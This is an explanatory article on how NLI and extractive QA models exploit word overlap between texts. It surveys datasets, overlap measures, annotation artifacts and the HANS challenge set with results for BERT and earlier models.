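# Word-overlap shortcuts in natural language inference and extractive question answering

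## The two tasks and the word-overlap shortcut

In natural language inference, a program decides whether one sentence follows from another. In extractive question answering, it answers a question by selecting a stretch of words from a given passage. Researchers use both tasks to test whether a program understands what it reads, but a program can do fairly well on either just by checking how many words the two texts share. This often works because a sentence that repeats the words of a passage usually repeats its meaning too. It fails when the same words have a different meaning, but ordinary test sets contain few such cases, so a program can score well despite this flaw.

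### Natural language inference

Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model must judge from the premise whether the hypothesis is true. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labeled *entailment* because a reader who accepts the premise will also accept the hypothesis. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is labeled *contradiction* because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is labeled *neutral* because it may or may not be true. Neutral and contradiction together make up *non-entailment*.

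The standard is an ordinary reader's judgment, which is looser than logical proof. It goes back to PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), which records a competition run by a European research network under the task's older name. The organisers counted a hypothesis as entailed if people would typically infer it using common background knowledge, even if it was very probable rather than certain. For example, one text described an airport shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The annotators accepted that he died in 1993, although in theory he could have died of his wounds the following year.

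The example with the dogs comes from the instructions for SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) present in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. To collect its 570,152 pairs, they showed existing photo captions, without the photos, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each caption, which served as the premise, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers independently chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became official. Individual workers agreed with the official label 89% of the time.

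SNLI covers only scenes that someone might photograph. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same procedure to build MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten kinds of English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Only five appear in the training data, so researchers can also test a model on kinds of text it has not trained on.

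In both projects the worker wrote the hypothesis with the premise on the screen, so it was easy to reuse the premise's words. One MNLI premise reads "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11." The worker's entailed sentence was "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11." Ten of its eleven words come from the premise. Most hypotheses did not copy the premise this closely. Williams and colleagues found that only 2.5% of SNLI hypotheses and 0.9% of MNLI hypotheses could be made by only deleting words from the premise. SNLI's instructions did not model close copying either, since their example "There are animals outdoors" shares only the word "are" with the caption about the dogs.

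The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items that a model labels correctly. How good a given accuracy is depends on the number of labels. A model that always gives the most common of SNLI's three labels scores about 34%. If neutral and contradiction are merged into "non-entailment", a model that always gives that label scores 66%.

### Extractive question answering

The best-known dataset for the second task is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). It contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, and the answer to every question is a stretch of words in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as a product of condensed water vapor "that falls under gravity". The answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

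Here too the workers could see the source text. Each worker read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. To discourage copying, Rajpurkar and colleagues told workers to avoid the paragraph's own words and disabled copy-and-paste for the paragraph. When they checked 192 questions by hand, every one differed in wording or grammar from the sentence that held its answer. But the questions still kept many of the paragraph's topic words, since it is hard to ask about precipitation, for example, without using the word.

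SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to one of the reference answers that people gave. F1 gives credit for partly right answers. It treats the two answers as unordered collections of words and combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, with recall *R*, the share of the reference answer's words that the model returned:

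$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". Scoring ignores the article "the", so the reference has four words. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.67, while exact match is zero. If a question has several reference answers, the model gets the best F1 among them, and the final score is the average over all questions. Human answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 on the original test set, and most of the mismatches came from including or leaving out words that didn't change the answer.

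F1 is itself a measure of shared words, but it compares an answer with another answer. The shortcut compares the question with the passage.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Researchers can apply a language model to either task by fine-tuning or prompting it. In fine-tuning, they take a model already trained on a large body of general text and train it further on labelled examples of the task. Most of the models in the first studies of the shortcut were older neural networks, which researchers trained on the task's labelled examples without starting from a pretrained language model. Researchers did fine-tune BERT, a 2018 model that uses the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT takes in a premise and a hypothesis, scores each of the three labels, and the label with the highest score is its answer. In prompting, the user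 puts instructions, sometimes with a few solved examples, into the input without changing the model's parameters. SNLI and MNLI are still used to test the large language models that people normally prompt. For example, *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses both as benchmarks for such models.

A model fine-tuned on MNLI has trained on nearly 400,000 pairs written under one set of instructions, so its behavior can reflect any regularity in how the workers wrote them. A prompted model is given a handful of pairs at most. If it also relies on shared words, the cause is probably something else, unless its general training text included the datasets.

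### Three nested rules for inference

Word overlap is the share of one text's words that also occur in the other. Two pairs from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which introduced the HANS test set, show that it can mislead. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge," but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Both pairs have full overlap, since every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and the two premises contain exactly the same words. A model that looks only at which words occur must therefore give both pairs the same answer, so one answer will be wrong. The overlap shortcut is relying on which words occur when the task calls for meaning. A counterexample is an item on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, like the second pair.

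McCoy and colleagues split the shortcut into three rules that a model might have learned.

| Rule | What the rule treats as entailed | A premise and hypothesis on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis built from the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Subsequence | Any contiguous stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
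| Constituent | Any complete phrase in the premise's parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

A parse tree is a diagram of how the words of a sentence group into phrases. In "The doctor near the actor danced", "the actor" is part of the phrase "near the actor", which is part of the subject, "the doctor near the actor". The words "the actor danced" are adjacent but don't form a phrase, so they satisfy the subsequence rule but not the constituent rule. "The artist slept", by contrast, is a complete clause in its premise, but the "if" before it means that the speaker never asserts it.

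The rules nest because every complete phrase is a contiguous stretch, and every contiguous stretch consists of words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap rule gets all three examples in the table wrong, while one that follows only the constituent rule gets just the last one wrong, so a tester can narrow down which rule a model has picked up. None of the rules applies to a hypothesis with a word that isn't in the premise.

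All three give the right answer often enough to be worth learning. For example, "The artist and the student called the judge" entails "The student called the judge", and "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails "The actor slept". Changing just "before" to "if" makes the second inference invalid.

These items also show why a test of the shortcut may need only two labels. Given the premise "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be labelled neutral, because the two may have helped each other, or a contradiction, because a reader would normally take the premise to suggest that the actor did not help the judge. McCoy and colleagues avoided this choice by labelling such pairs non-entailment and counting either answer as correct.

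### The same shortcut in question answering

A question can't be true or false, so in question answering the shortcut is to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and return a phrase of the right type from it, such as a date for "when" or a person for "who". Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, describe a close variant that looks for question words near the candidate answer instead of scoring whole sentences. In their example, the question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first mentions building activity in palaces and churches generally, then lists two palaces and the church, each with its years in brackets. A careful reader would connect the two sentences, but the shortcut can return the correct answer, 1688–1692, just by finding the dates next to "St. Kazimierz Church".

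Both halves of the rule seem to be needed. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried a baseline that kept candidate phrases from the sentences with the greatest overlap and chose among them by a further word-matching score, but it reached an F1 of only 20% on SQuAD. Weissenborn and colleagues trained a simple model that scored every span of up to ten words on how well it fitted the expected answer type and on how many question words appeared within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. It added the two scores and reached 56.2%. Some of that gain must come from training, which the earlier baseline lacked, so answer types cannot explain all of it.

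Their stronger system, FastQA, was a neural network that read the passage in order, with marks on the words that also occurred in the question. In a stripped-down version, one simple yes-or-no mark raised F1 from 58.2% to 71.8%, partly because the network would otherwise have read the passage before it had any information about the question. The full FastQA scored 77.1% on the test set, against 77.9% for the best system then on the public leaderboard, although it lacked the elaborate word-by-word comparison of question and passage that its rivals used.

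Weissenborn and colleagues then checked individual answers by hand. The shortcut accounted for about 44 of 50 correct answers and about 35 of 55 errors. They concluded that FastQA, and probably its competitors, had mostly learned the shortcut. The 44 correct answers are weak evidence for this, since a model that understood the passage would have given the same ones, but they do show how many SQuAD questions the shortcut can answer. The errors are better evidence. For example, when asked for the date of the record low temperature in Fresno, FastQA failed to return January 6, 1913. The passage's other date, July 8, 1905, is that of the record high and is closer to the words "temperature" and "Fresno".

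In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) describe the underlying weakness as a failure to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

### Overlap as an openly used method

Researchers deliberately built word overlap into their systems long before anyone called it a shortcut. It was the most basic component of the entries in the 2005 PASCAL competition. The test set had 800 pairs, half true and half false. A system built outside the competition that used only word overlap reached 56.8% accuracy. The submitted systems, some of which used logical theorem provers, mostly scored between 50% and 60%.

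Bos and Markert, in *Combining Shallow and Deep NLP Methods for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, entered one version with a theorem prover and one without. The version without it gave each word *h* of the hypothesis *H* a weight *w(h)*, higher for rarer words. It added the weights of the words that also occurred in the text *T*, subtracted the rest and divided by the total:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{h \in H,\, h \in T} w(h) \;-\; \sum_{h \in H,\, h \notin T} w(h)}{\sum_{h \in H} w(h)}$$

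The score runs from −1 for no shared words to 1 for full overlap, and the system answered "true" whenever the score exceeded about 0.16. If all words had equal weight, that would mean sharing more than about 58% of them. This version got 55.5% of the test pairs right, and adding the theorem prover raised that to 56.25%, a gain of six pairs out of 800. The prover also made errors on sentences with overlapping words. For example, it derived "Lyon is the capital of France" from "Lyon is actually the gastronomic capital of France."

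The way the organisers chose the pairs explains much of why overlap looks almost worthless, with figures near 55%. They had asked their annotators to avoid a strong link between overlap and entailment, and the annotators overcorrected, so that among pairs with very high overlap, false ones outnumbered true ones. Bos and Markert found that in the test set a score above 0.92 indicated "false".

One part of the data, which was closer to ordinary text, consisted of sentence pairs that shared many words and came from different news articles about the same story. Jijkoun and de Rijke (2006), in *Recognizing Textual Entailment*, report that simple word overlap gave the right answer for 86% of these pairs, compared with 54.3% of the whole test set. If two reporters' sentences about the same event share most of their words, they probably do say the same thing. Without the news pairs, even Jijkoun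 and de Rijke's more refined system, which also gave credit for similar words and checked for "not", fell to 51.2%, about the same as guessing.

Overlap was still a standard feature when SNLI appeared ten years later. Bowman and colleagues trained a classifier whose inputs included the number and percentage of shared words. With only overlap, sentence length and a related count of shared word sequences as inputs, it reached 50.4% accuracy on three labels, well above the 34% from always giving the same label. With the actual words as inputs, it reached 78.2%. Overlap therefore carried some information about the label, but far from all of it. All of their models misjudged the pair "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" and "A soup bowl prepares a woman." They also all accepted "A man bit a dog" as following from a caption in which a German shepherd bites a man.

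## Measuring word overlap in a dataset

A model can score well with the overlap shortcut only if overlap predicts the right answers in the data. A researcher can check this without running the models being tested, by giving each item an overlap score and comparing the scores with the labels. However, there is no standard formula for overlap, and the choice can change the result a lot.

### Choosing a formula

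The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "Two dogs run through a field to catch a stick" form a neutral pair, since the dogs may be running for some other reason.

The researcher first has to decide whether to compare words as written or as lemmas, the forms a dictionary lists. As written, "run" and "running" are different words, and the sentences share five: "two", "dogs", "through", "a" and "field". With lemmas they share six, because "running" becomes "run". Lemmas help catch a hypothesis that copies the premise and changes only a tense or a plural.

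Measures of word overlap differ in whether they count function words such as "a", "are" and "through". Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, keep them when comparing questions with passages, because even these words can help to locate an answer. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, drop them for question answering, along with proper names. Dropping them prevents unrelated sentences from being scored as similar just because both contain "the" and "is". But many standard lists of function words include "not", so if a measure drops the words on such a list and compares lemmas, it treats "The dog barked" and "The dog did not bark" as identical.

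The choice of denominator matters most. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, divide the number of shared words by the number of words in the hypothesis. For sentence pairs, Bandel and colleagues divide by the number of words in whichever text is shorter. If *P* is the set of words in the premise and *H* the set in the hypothesis, the two formulas are:

$$\frac{|P \cap H|}{|H|} \qquad\qquad \frac{|P \cap H|}{\min(|P|,\,|H|)}$$

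A third measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words that occur in either text. The table shows all three measures for the two-dogs example, counting each distinct word once and treating "are", "through", "a" and "to" as function words.

| What counts | Shared / hypothesis | Shared / shorter text | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
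| All words, as written | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/11 = 0.45 |
| All words, as lemmas | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Content words, as written | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Content words, as lemmas | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

So the same pair can score anything from 0.43 to 1.00. The score of 1.00 is misleading because the premise doesn't mention a stick. The pair gets that score because the premise is the shorter text and all of its content words recur in the hypothesis. Hypotheses are usually shorter than their premises, so the first two formulas mostly agree, but they differ when a hypothesis adds information, as neutral hypotheses often do.

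For testing the lexical overlap rule, it makes most sense to count all words as written and divide the number of shared words by the number in the hypothesis. A score of 1 then means full overlap, the condition the rule depends on. The Jaccard index can't show whether overlap is full. Every word in "A little kid in blue sledding" appears in the SNLI premise "A little kid in blue is sledding down a snowy hill", but the index is only 0.6 because the premise has other words too.

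Counting repeated words can change the overlap score. Rajaee and colleagues count every occurrence in their worked examples, so the second "a" in the hypothesis about the dogs raises its score from 5/9 to 6/10.

For question answering, Shinoda and colleagues use the first formula with the question *Q* in place of the hypothesis and the passage *C* in place of the premise:

$$\frac{|Q \cap C|}{|Q|}$$

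If the passage is the sentence about the dogs and the question is "Where are the two dogs running?", four of the question's six words match, so the score is 0.67. With content words only, it is 1.00. Punctuation can also affect the score. For one of their examples, "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?", they give an overlap of 4/14, or 0.29. The question has only twelve words, so the count must include the comma and the question mark, and the comma is one of the four matches. Without punctuation, the score would be 3/12, or 0.25.

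The overlap score for a question also depends on how much of the passage it is compared with, because a longer text tends to contain more of the question's words by chance. Bandel and colleagues compare an answerable question with the sentence that contains the answer and one sentence on either side. An unanswerable question has no such sentence, so they compare it with the whole passage. This is reasonable, but equal scores for the two kinds of question don't show equal overlap, because the unanswerable ones were compared with more text.

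### Setting thresholds

Researchers divide the scores into levels to compare groups of items. For question answering, Bandel and colleagues call scores above 0.85 high and scores up to 0.4 low. Shinoda and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.3 after examining the distribution of scores in SQuAD, and they treat questions at or below it as hard. The two low groups are not comparable because one team counts function words and the other doesn't.

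Rajaee and colleagues use seven levels of overlap for inference: no overlap, full overlap and five equal steps in between. Keeping full overlap separate is useful because a single new word can determine the label. One of their SNLI premises describes two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball, and the hypothesis is the same sentence with "women" instead of "men". Eleven of its twelve words match, for a score of 0.92, but the new word makes the hypothesis false. A model could detect that word without using the order of the others. At full overlap there is no new word, so the model has to use word order or sentence structure.

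### How often the rule is right in MNLI

The simplest way to test what overlap predicts is to count the labels at each level of overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted the labels for their three rules in the MNLI training set, which has 392,702 pairs.

| Rule | Entailed | Not entailed | Share entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

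The lexical overlap rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to, although only about a third of all MNLI pairs are entailed. Each row of the table includes the pairs in the rows below it. Without the subsequence pairs, 1,073 pairs remain, in which the hypothesis reorders the premise's words or picks them from separate places. Of these, 884 (82%) are entailed, so the rule is least reliable when the hypothesis does more than copy a stretch of the premise.

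The 2,419 full-overlap pairs make up about 0.6% of the training set. Williams and colleagues put the share of hypotheses made only by deleting words from the premise at 0.9%. That share should not be larger than 0.6%, because every such hypothesis has full overlap, so the two teams must have counted words differently or used different parts of the dataset. These pairs are rare by either count, and a model that got all 261 counterexamples wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy on the training set.

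A model could get 133 of the counterexamples right with a second shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever the premise has a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". The other 128 make up about one in 3,000 training pairs. In one of them the premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency." In another, the premise mentions a column arguing that liberal education reform has failed, and the hypothesis states the failure as fact.

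MNLI covers many kinds of text, so McCoy and colleagues suspect that counterexamples are this rare in any inference dataset that crowdworkers wrote in the same way. How a model responds to so few counterexamples depends on the model as well as the data.

### Baselines that see only the overlap

Counting only pairs with full overlap leaves out 99.4% of MNLI. To cover the whole dataset, a researcher can use an overlap-only baseline, a classifier whose only input is each item's overlap score. The researcher chooses cut-offs, assigns a label to each range of scores, and compares the classifier's performance with guessing. If the classifier does better than guessing, overlap predicts the labels.

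Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, ran this check on a new inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture. They had GPT-5.2 write the pairs and told it not to let entailed hypotheses share too many words with their premises. Their baseline measured overlap with the Jaccard index and predicted "entailment" for high overlap, "contradiction" for medium and "neutral" for low. It scored 56.95% before any filtering, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three labels, so the instructions had clearly not removed the link between overlap and label.

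The team then filtered out every pair that either of two classifiers labelled correctly. One was a logistic regression on the words in the pair, and the other was DeBERTa-v3, which others had already trained for inference. On the pairs left after the first round, which form the normal set, the overlap baseline still scored 54.09%. Across the normal and hard sets together, overlap averaged 0.41 for entailment, 0.34 for contradiction and 0.30 for neutral. One likely reason the filtering had such a small effect is that a logistic regression of this kind adds up a separate weight for each word, so it cannot check whether a word occurs in both texts.

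GPT-5.2 rewrote the rejected pairs, and those that later passed both filters became the hard set. The baseline fell to 39.66% on this set, which may be no better than always giving the same answer, even though it looks slightly above chance. The scores are weighted F1, an average of each label's F1 weighted by how common the label is, and the hard set has more entailed pairs than others. If 60% of its labels were "entailment", for example, always giving that answer would score 45%.

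A similar rule based on the length of the hypothesis scored 39.02% on the normal set but 54.04% on the hard set. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the rise to the uneven labels. The rise is still a reason to check for other simple cues after filtering for one.

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) measured word overlap in multiple-choice questions about articles of around 5,000 words and punctuation marks. For each of the four options, they computed the share of its words that occur in the article. Choosing the option with the highest share gave the right answer 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

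This check shows that the correct options don't repeat the article's words more than the wrong ones do. Overlap could still be useful for these questions, because the check ignores the question. In a separate experiment, Pang and colleagues selected sentences from the article by how many of the question's words they contained, and gave about 300 words of these sentences to a fine-tuned model. The model answered 53.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.3% for the same type of model trained and tested without the article. Matching words between question and article therefore helped to find relevant text.

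Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, built a stronger baseline for MNLI. They masked every word that did not occur in both premise and hypothesis, and fine-tuned BART, a pretrained language model, on what was left. It reached 56.3% accuracy, against about 35% for always giving the most common label. The model's input includes which words match and where they are, not just an overlap score, so its accuracy is better read as a measure of everything the shared words reveal, including their order.

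*Usable information* measures, in bits, how much better a particular model predicts the labels when it has the input than when it doesn't. For the language model T5-base, *Data Checklist* (2024) finds 0.969 bits of usable information in SNLI, almost 30% of which is available from just the words that the premise and hypothesis share.

Asael and colleagues argue that a model given only the shared words should do no better than chance. That seems too strict, since overlap and entailment are somewhat linked even in natural text, as the news pairs in the PASCAL competition showed. A high score from this baseline shows that a model could do well by using overlap, but whether the dataset exaggerates the natural link depends on how people made the dataset.

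### How the making of a dataset creates the link

The quickest way for a worker to write a sentence that follows from a premise is to delete part of the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found signs that many SNLI workers did this. The premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs, but in only 0.2% of other pairs. Since the three labels are about equally common, around 96% of SNLI pairs with full overlap must be entailed. Entailed hypotheses also tended to be short, as they would be if workers had cut words from the premise.

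Neutral hypotheses need information that the premise lacks, and workers often supplied it by adding a purpose or a cause, which brings in new words and lowers the overlap. But workers also lowered the overlap of entailed hypotheses, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", one worker wrote the entailed hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock." Only four of its ten words are in the premise. The neutral hypothesis, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", shares six of twelve, so the overlap shortcut would favour it over the entailed one.

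Annotators who check the labels can also strengthen the link between word overlap and entailment. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) describes a tendency among annotators to accept a hypothesis that shares many words with the premise even when it doesn't strictly follow. In one pair, the premise says that the white townsfolk make something sound convincing, and the hypothesis says that they think it sounds convincing. If this happens often, some pairs in a dataset fit the rule that high overlap means entailment because the annotators used something like that rule themselves.

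Shinoda and colleagues examined four neural question generators and found that their questions shared even more words with the passage than the human-written questions in SQuAD do. Adding such generated questions to a training set would strengthen the link between word overlap and the correct answer.

### What the data cannot show about a model

These measurements describe the labels, and a model trained on the data may use all, part or none of the link between overlap and label. Rajaee and colleagues found, for example, that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI was strongly biased towards entailment at full overlap but not at the level just below. The link can also matter when there is no overlap. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), the entailed SNLI pairs that were hardest for BERT were those with no shared words.

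A high score for an overlap baseline doesn't show that a better model gets its score the same way. Asael and colleagues fine-tuned BART on complete MNLI pairs, and it labelled 86% of the development set correctly. It still reached 80% on the pairs that the shared-words classifier got wrong, so it must have been using much more than the shared words. The lower accuracy on those pairs could reflect some reliance on overlap, or the pairs could be harder.

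Models trained on the same data can differ widely in how much they rely on word overlap. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned several models on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS. After one pass through the training data, the smaller of their two BERT models got only 3.6% of the counterexamples right. The larger version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, got 92.4% right after six passes. Both had trained on the same few hundred counterexamples in MNLI, so counting those examples could not have predicted which model would rely on overlap.

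## Testing an inference model on pairs that share their words

Researchers have to test a model on counterexamples to find out whether it uses the overlap shortcut. They collect these in *challenge sets*, where a model that uses a given shortcut must fail a known part of the set. The best-known challenge set for the overlap shortcut is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues built around their three rules.

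### Building HANS

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates for which the rule gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of them. In one template for the subsequence rule, the premise is "The *N₁* *P* the *N₂* *V*" and the hypothesis is "The *N₂* *V*", where *N* stands for a noun, *P* for a preposition and *V* for a verb. This template produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran."

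Each narrower rule is a special case of a broader one, so the team excluded the narrower cases from the broader groups. No hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is a contiguous stretch of its premise, and no hypothesis in the subsequence group is a complete phrase in its premise.

McCoy and colleagues used two controls to rule out other explanations for a right or wrong answer. A model could reject "The book read the student" because books don't read, without comparing it with the premise, so they chose a vocabulary in which any noun could sensibly be the subject of any verb, as with doctors, lawyers and actors who see or visit one another. A model could also fail because it hadn't learned how a verb is used. To see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", it has to know that a whole clause can follow "believed". They therefore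 used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set, in each sentence pattern the item depends on.

McCoy and colleagues converted a model's three labels to the two that HANS uses by taking the highest-scoring label, then counting neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. They could instead have added the neutral and contradiction scores and compared the sum with the entailment score. The two methods can disagree. If a model assigns 0.40 to entailment, 0.35 to neutral and 0.25 to contradiction, the first method yields "entailment" and the second "non-entailment". The choice made little difference because the models almost always assigned more than half of the probability to one label.

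Merging the neutral and contradiction labels into non-entailment favours that answer. A model that picked one of the three original labels at random would get about 67% of the counterexamples right and 33% of the entailed pairs. A low score on the counterexamples is therefore stronger evidence of a word-overlap shortcut than a comparison with the usual 50% chance level suggests.

### Results for four models

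McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. Decomposable Attention matches words between the two sentences and ignores their order. ESIM processes each sentence as a sequence, and SPINN combines words according to a parse tree. The fourth model was the smaller version of BERT. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI test set | Rule right: lexical overlap | Rule right: subsequence | Rule right: constituent | Rule wrong: lexical overlap | Rule wrong: subsequence | Rule wrong: constituent |
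|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" for nearly every pair. Their MNLI scores didn't reveal this, and the models rank differently on MNLI than on the counterexamples. SPINN had the lowest MNLI score but did better than ESIM on all three kinds of counterexample.

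Decomposable Attention could not have done well without word order. BERT does receive word order, so its failures need another explanation.

BERT's results on individual HANS templates show where it used more than the shared words. Most templates with one label have a close counterpart with the other, so BERT's accuracy can be compared on similar sentences.

| Pattern | Entailed example | BERT | Non-entailed example | BERT |
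|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive premise | "The authors were supported by the tourists." / "The tourists supported the authors." | 100% | "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | 0% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors." / "The secretaries saw the actors." | 77% | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." / "The presidents saw the tourists." | 39% |
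| Clause after a linking word | "Because the banker ran, …" / "The banker ran." | 100% | "Unless the senators ran, …" / "The senators ran." | 50% |
| Clause after a verb | "The president remembered that the actors performed." / "The actors performed." | 99% | "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker." / "The lawyer saw the banker." | 22% |
| Opening adverb | "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager." / "The lawyers advised the manager." | 100% | "Probably the artists saw the authors." / "The artists saw the authors." | 8% |

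On conjunctions, BERT correctly answered "non-entailment" for 39% of the non-entailed pairs, its best result on the lexical overlap counterexamples. But it also gave that answer for 23% of the entailed pairs, leaving its accuracy on those at 77%. It was therefore only slightly better at telling the two apart than a model that rejects some of these pairs at random. It distinguished them more clearly in sentences with "because" and "unless", where it rejected half of the non-entailed pairs and none of the entailed ones.

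On simple subject-object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT scored 0%. It also scored 0% when the hypothesis was the main clause of a sentence with "if" or "unless". For sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it often correctly labeled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed, but it always labeled "The lawyer danced" as entailed.

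### Whether the items are too hard

A model's low score on HANS would mean little if people couldn't answer the items either, so McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of them to 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker judged 57 HANS pairs and ten easy control pairs, in which the hypothesis either repeated the premise or added "not". The team excluded anyone who missed a control, which left 95 people. Those 95 averaged 76%, well below the 92% that workers from the same site had scored on MNLI in an earlier test. Three linguists who had not heard of HANS averaged 97%.

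HANS is thus harder than MNLI for an ordinary reader, but the crowdworkers' errors weren't mostly on the non-entailed pairs, as they would have been with the overlap shortcut. The crowdworkers got 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed ones right, so they didn't lean towards either answer. Haste may explain part of their low score, since the people the team kept spent 8.9 seconds on each pair and those it discarded spent 4.2.

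Despite these averages, a few sentence types mislead people in the same direction as the models. In a psychology experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterward that Jerry had played the violin, although the sentence doesn't mean this. HANS has a template of this kind, and a model's errors on it are weaker evidence of a shortcut than errors on a subject-object swap.

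The items are also within the models' reach, since BERT scored close to 100% after the team added HANS-like pairs to its training data.

### The heuristic gap

The difference between the two halves of HANS can be expressed as a single number, the *heuristic gap*:

$$\text{heuristic gap} = \text{accuracy where the shortcut is right} - \text{accuracy on counterexamples}$$

BERT's three accuracies on cases where the rules are right average 97.3%, and its three on counterexamples average 12.0%, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap is 89 points for SPINN, 97 for Decomposable Attention, 98 for ESIM and −2 for the crowdworkers.

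Both accuracies should come from the same challenge set. The two halves of HANS have nearly the same words and similar sentence structures. MNLI has different vocabulary, longer sentences and three labels, any of which could contribute to the difference between BERT's 84% on MNLI and its 12% on the counterexamples.

The gap measures how strongly a model favors the shortcut's answer, not how well it does the task. A model that guesses by coin toss and a perfect model both have a gap of zero. Researchers should therefore also report the average of the two accuracies, which is 50% for the coin-tossing model and 100% for the perfect one. A model that always answers "entailment" also averages 50%, but its gap is 100 points. BERT's average of 55% is close to the coin-tossing model's, and only the gap shows how differently the two behave.

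A gap from a single training run can be misleading. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same BERT model on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the lexical overlap counterexamples ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28%. On the entailed pairs for the same rule, every run scored between 93% and 98%. The heuristic gap for lexical overlap was around 90 points in the worst run and around 40 in the best.

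Accuracy on subject-object swaps varied even more, from 0% to 66%. The average over 100 runs was 19%, so BERT's 0% in the original study was partly bad luck. Other failures were consistent across runs, with no run getting more than 4% of the passive counterexamples or 14% of all subsequence counterexamples right.

The standard deviation for the lexical overlap counterexamples was 12 points. With that much variation, an average of five runs would still typically be about 5 points from the true average. A researcher who compares two models on HANS needs several runs of each, or a difference much larger than this.

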